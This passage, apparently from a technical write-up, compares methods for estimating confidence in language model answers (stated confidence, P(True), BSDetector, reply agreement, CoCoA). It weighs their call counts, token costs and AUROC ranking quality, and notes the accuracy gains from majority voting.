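|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 1 | 10,000 |
| P(True), one reply | 2 | 10,100 |
| Equal mix, two replies | 2 | 20,000 |
| BSDetector | 8 | 60,200 |
| Agreement, eight replies | 8 | 80,000 |
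| CoCoA, one answer and ten samples | 11 | 110,000 |

Methods that make the same number of calls can take different amounts of compute. BSDetector and agreement among eight replies both make eight calls, but two of BSDetector's are short follow-up questions. These take little compute only if the model answers them immediately. In the study of reasoning models, a separate judging pass could use up to 60,000 tokens, as many as the original answer, and it improved the ranking much less than a second reply did. Some services return several replies from one call, and Hobelsberger and colleagues found little difference in quality between this and separate calls, but the model still has to generate every reply.

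For reasoning models, the equal mix from two replies gives the best trade-off between ranking quality and token use in these results. It uses a quarter of the tokens of eight-reply agreement and ranked answers better in all three subject areas. Six more replies would raise its AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 in the other two areas, but would use four times as many tokens in total.

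Extra replies can be worth generating if they also improve the answer. A vote needs at least three replies to settle a disagreement. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' test, taking the majority answer from five replies raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65% to 78%. A user who already samples replies for a vote can compute agreement from them without generating more, and asking the model to include a confidence score in each reply adds only a few tokens.
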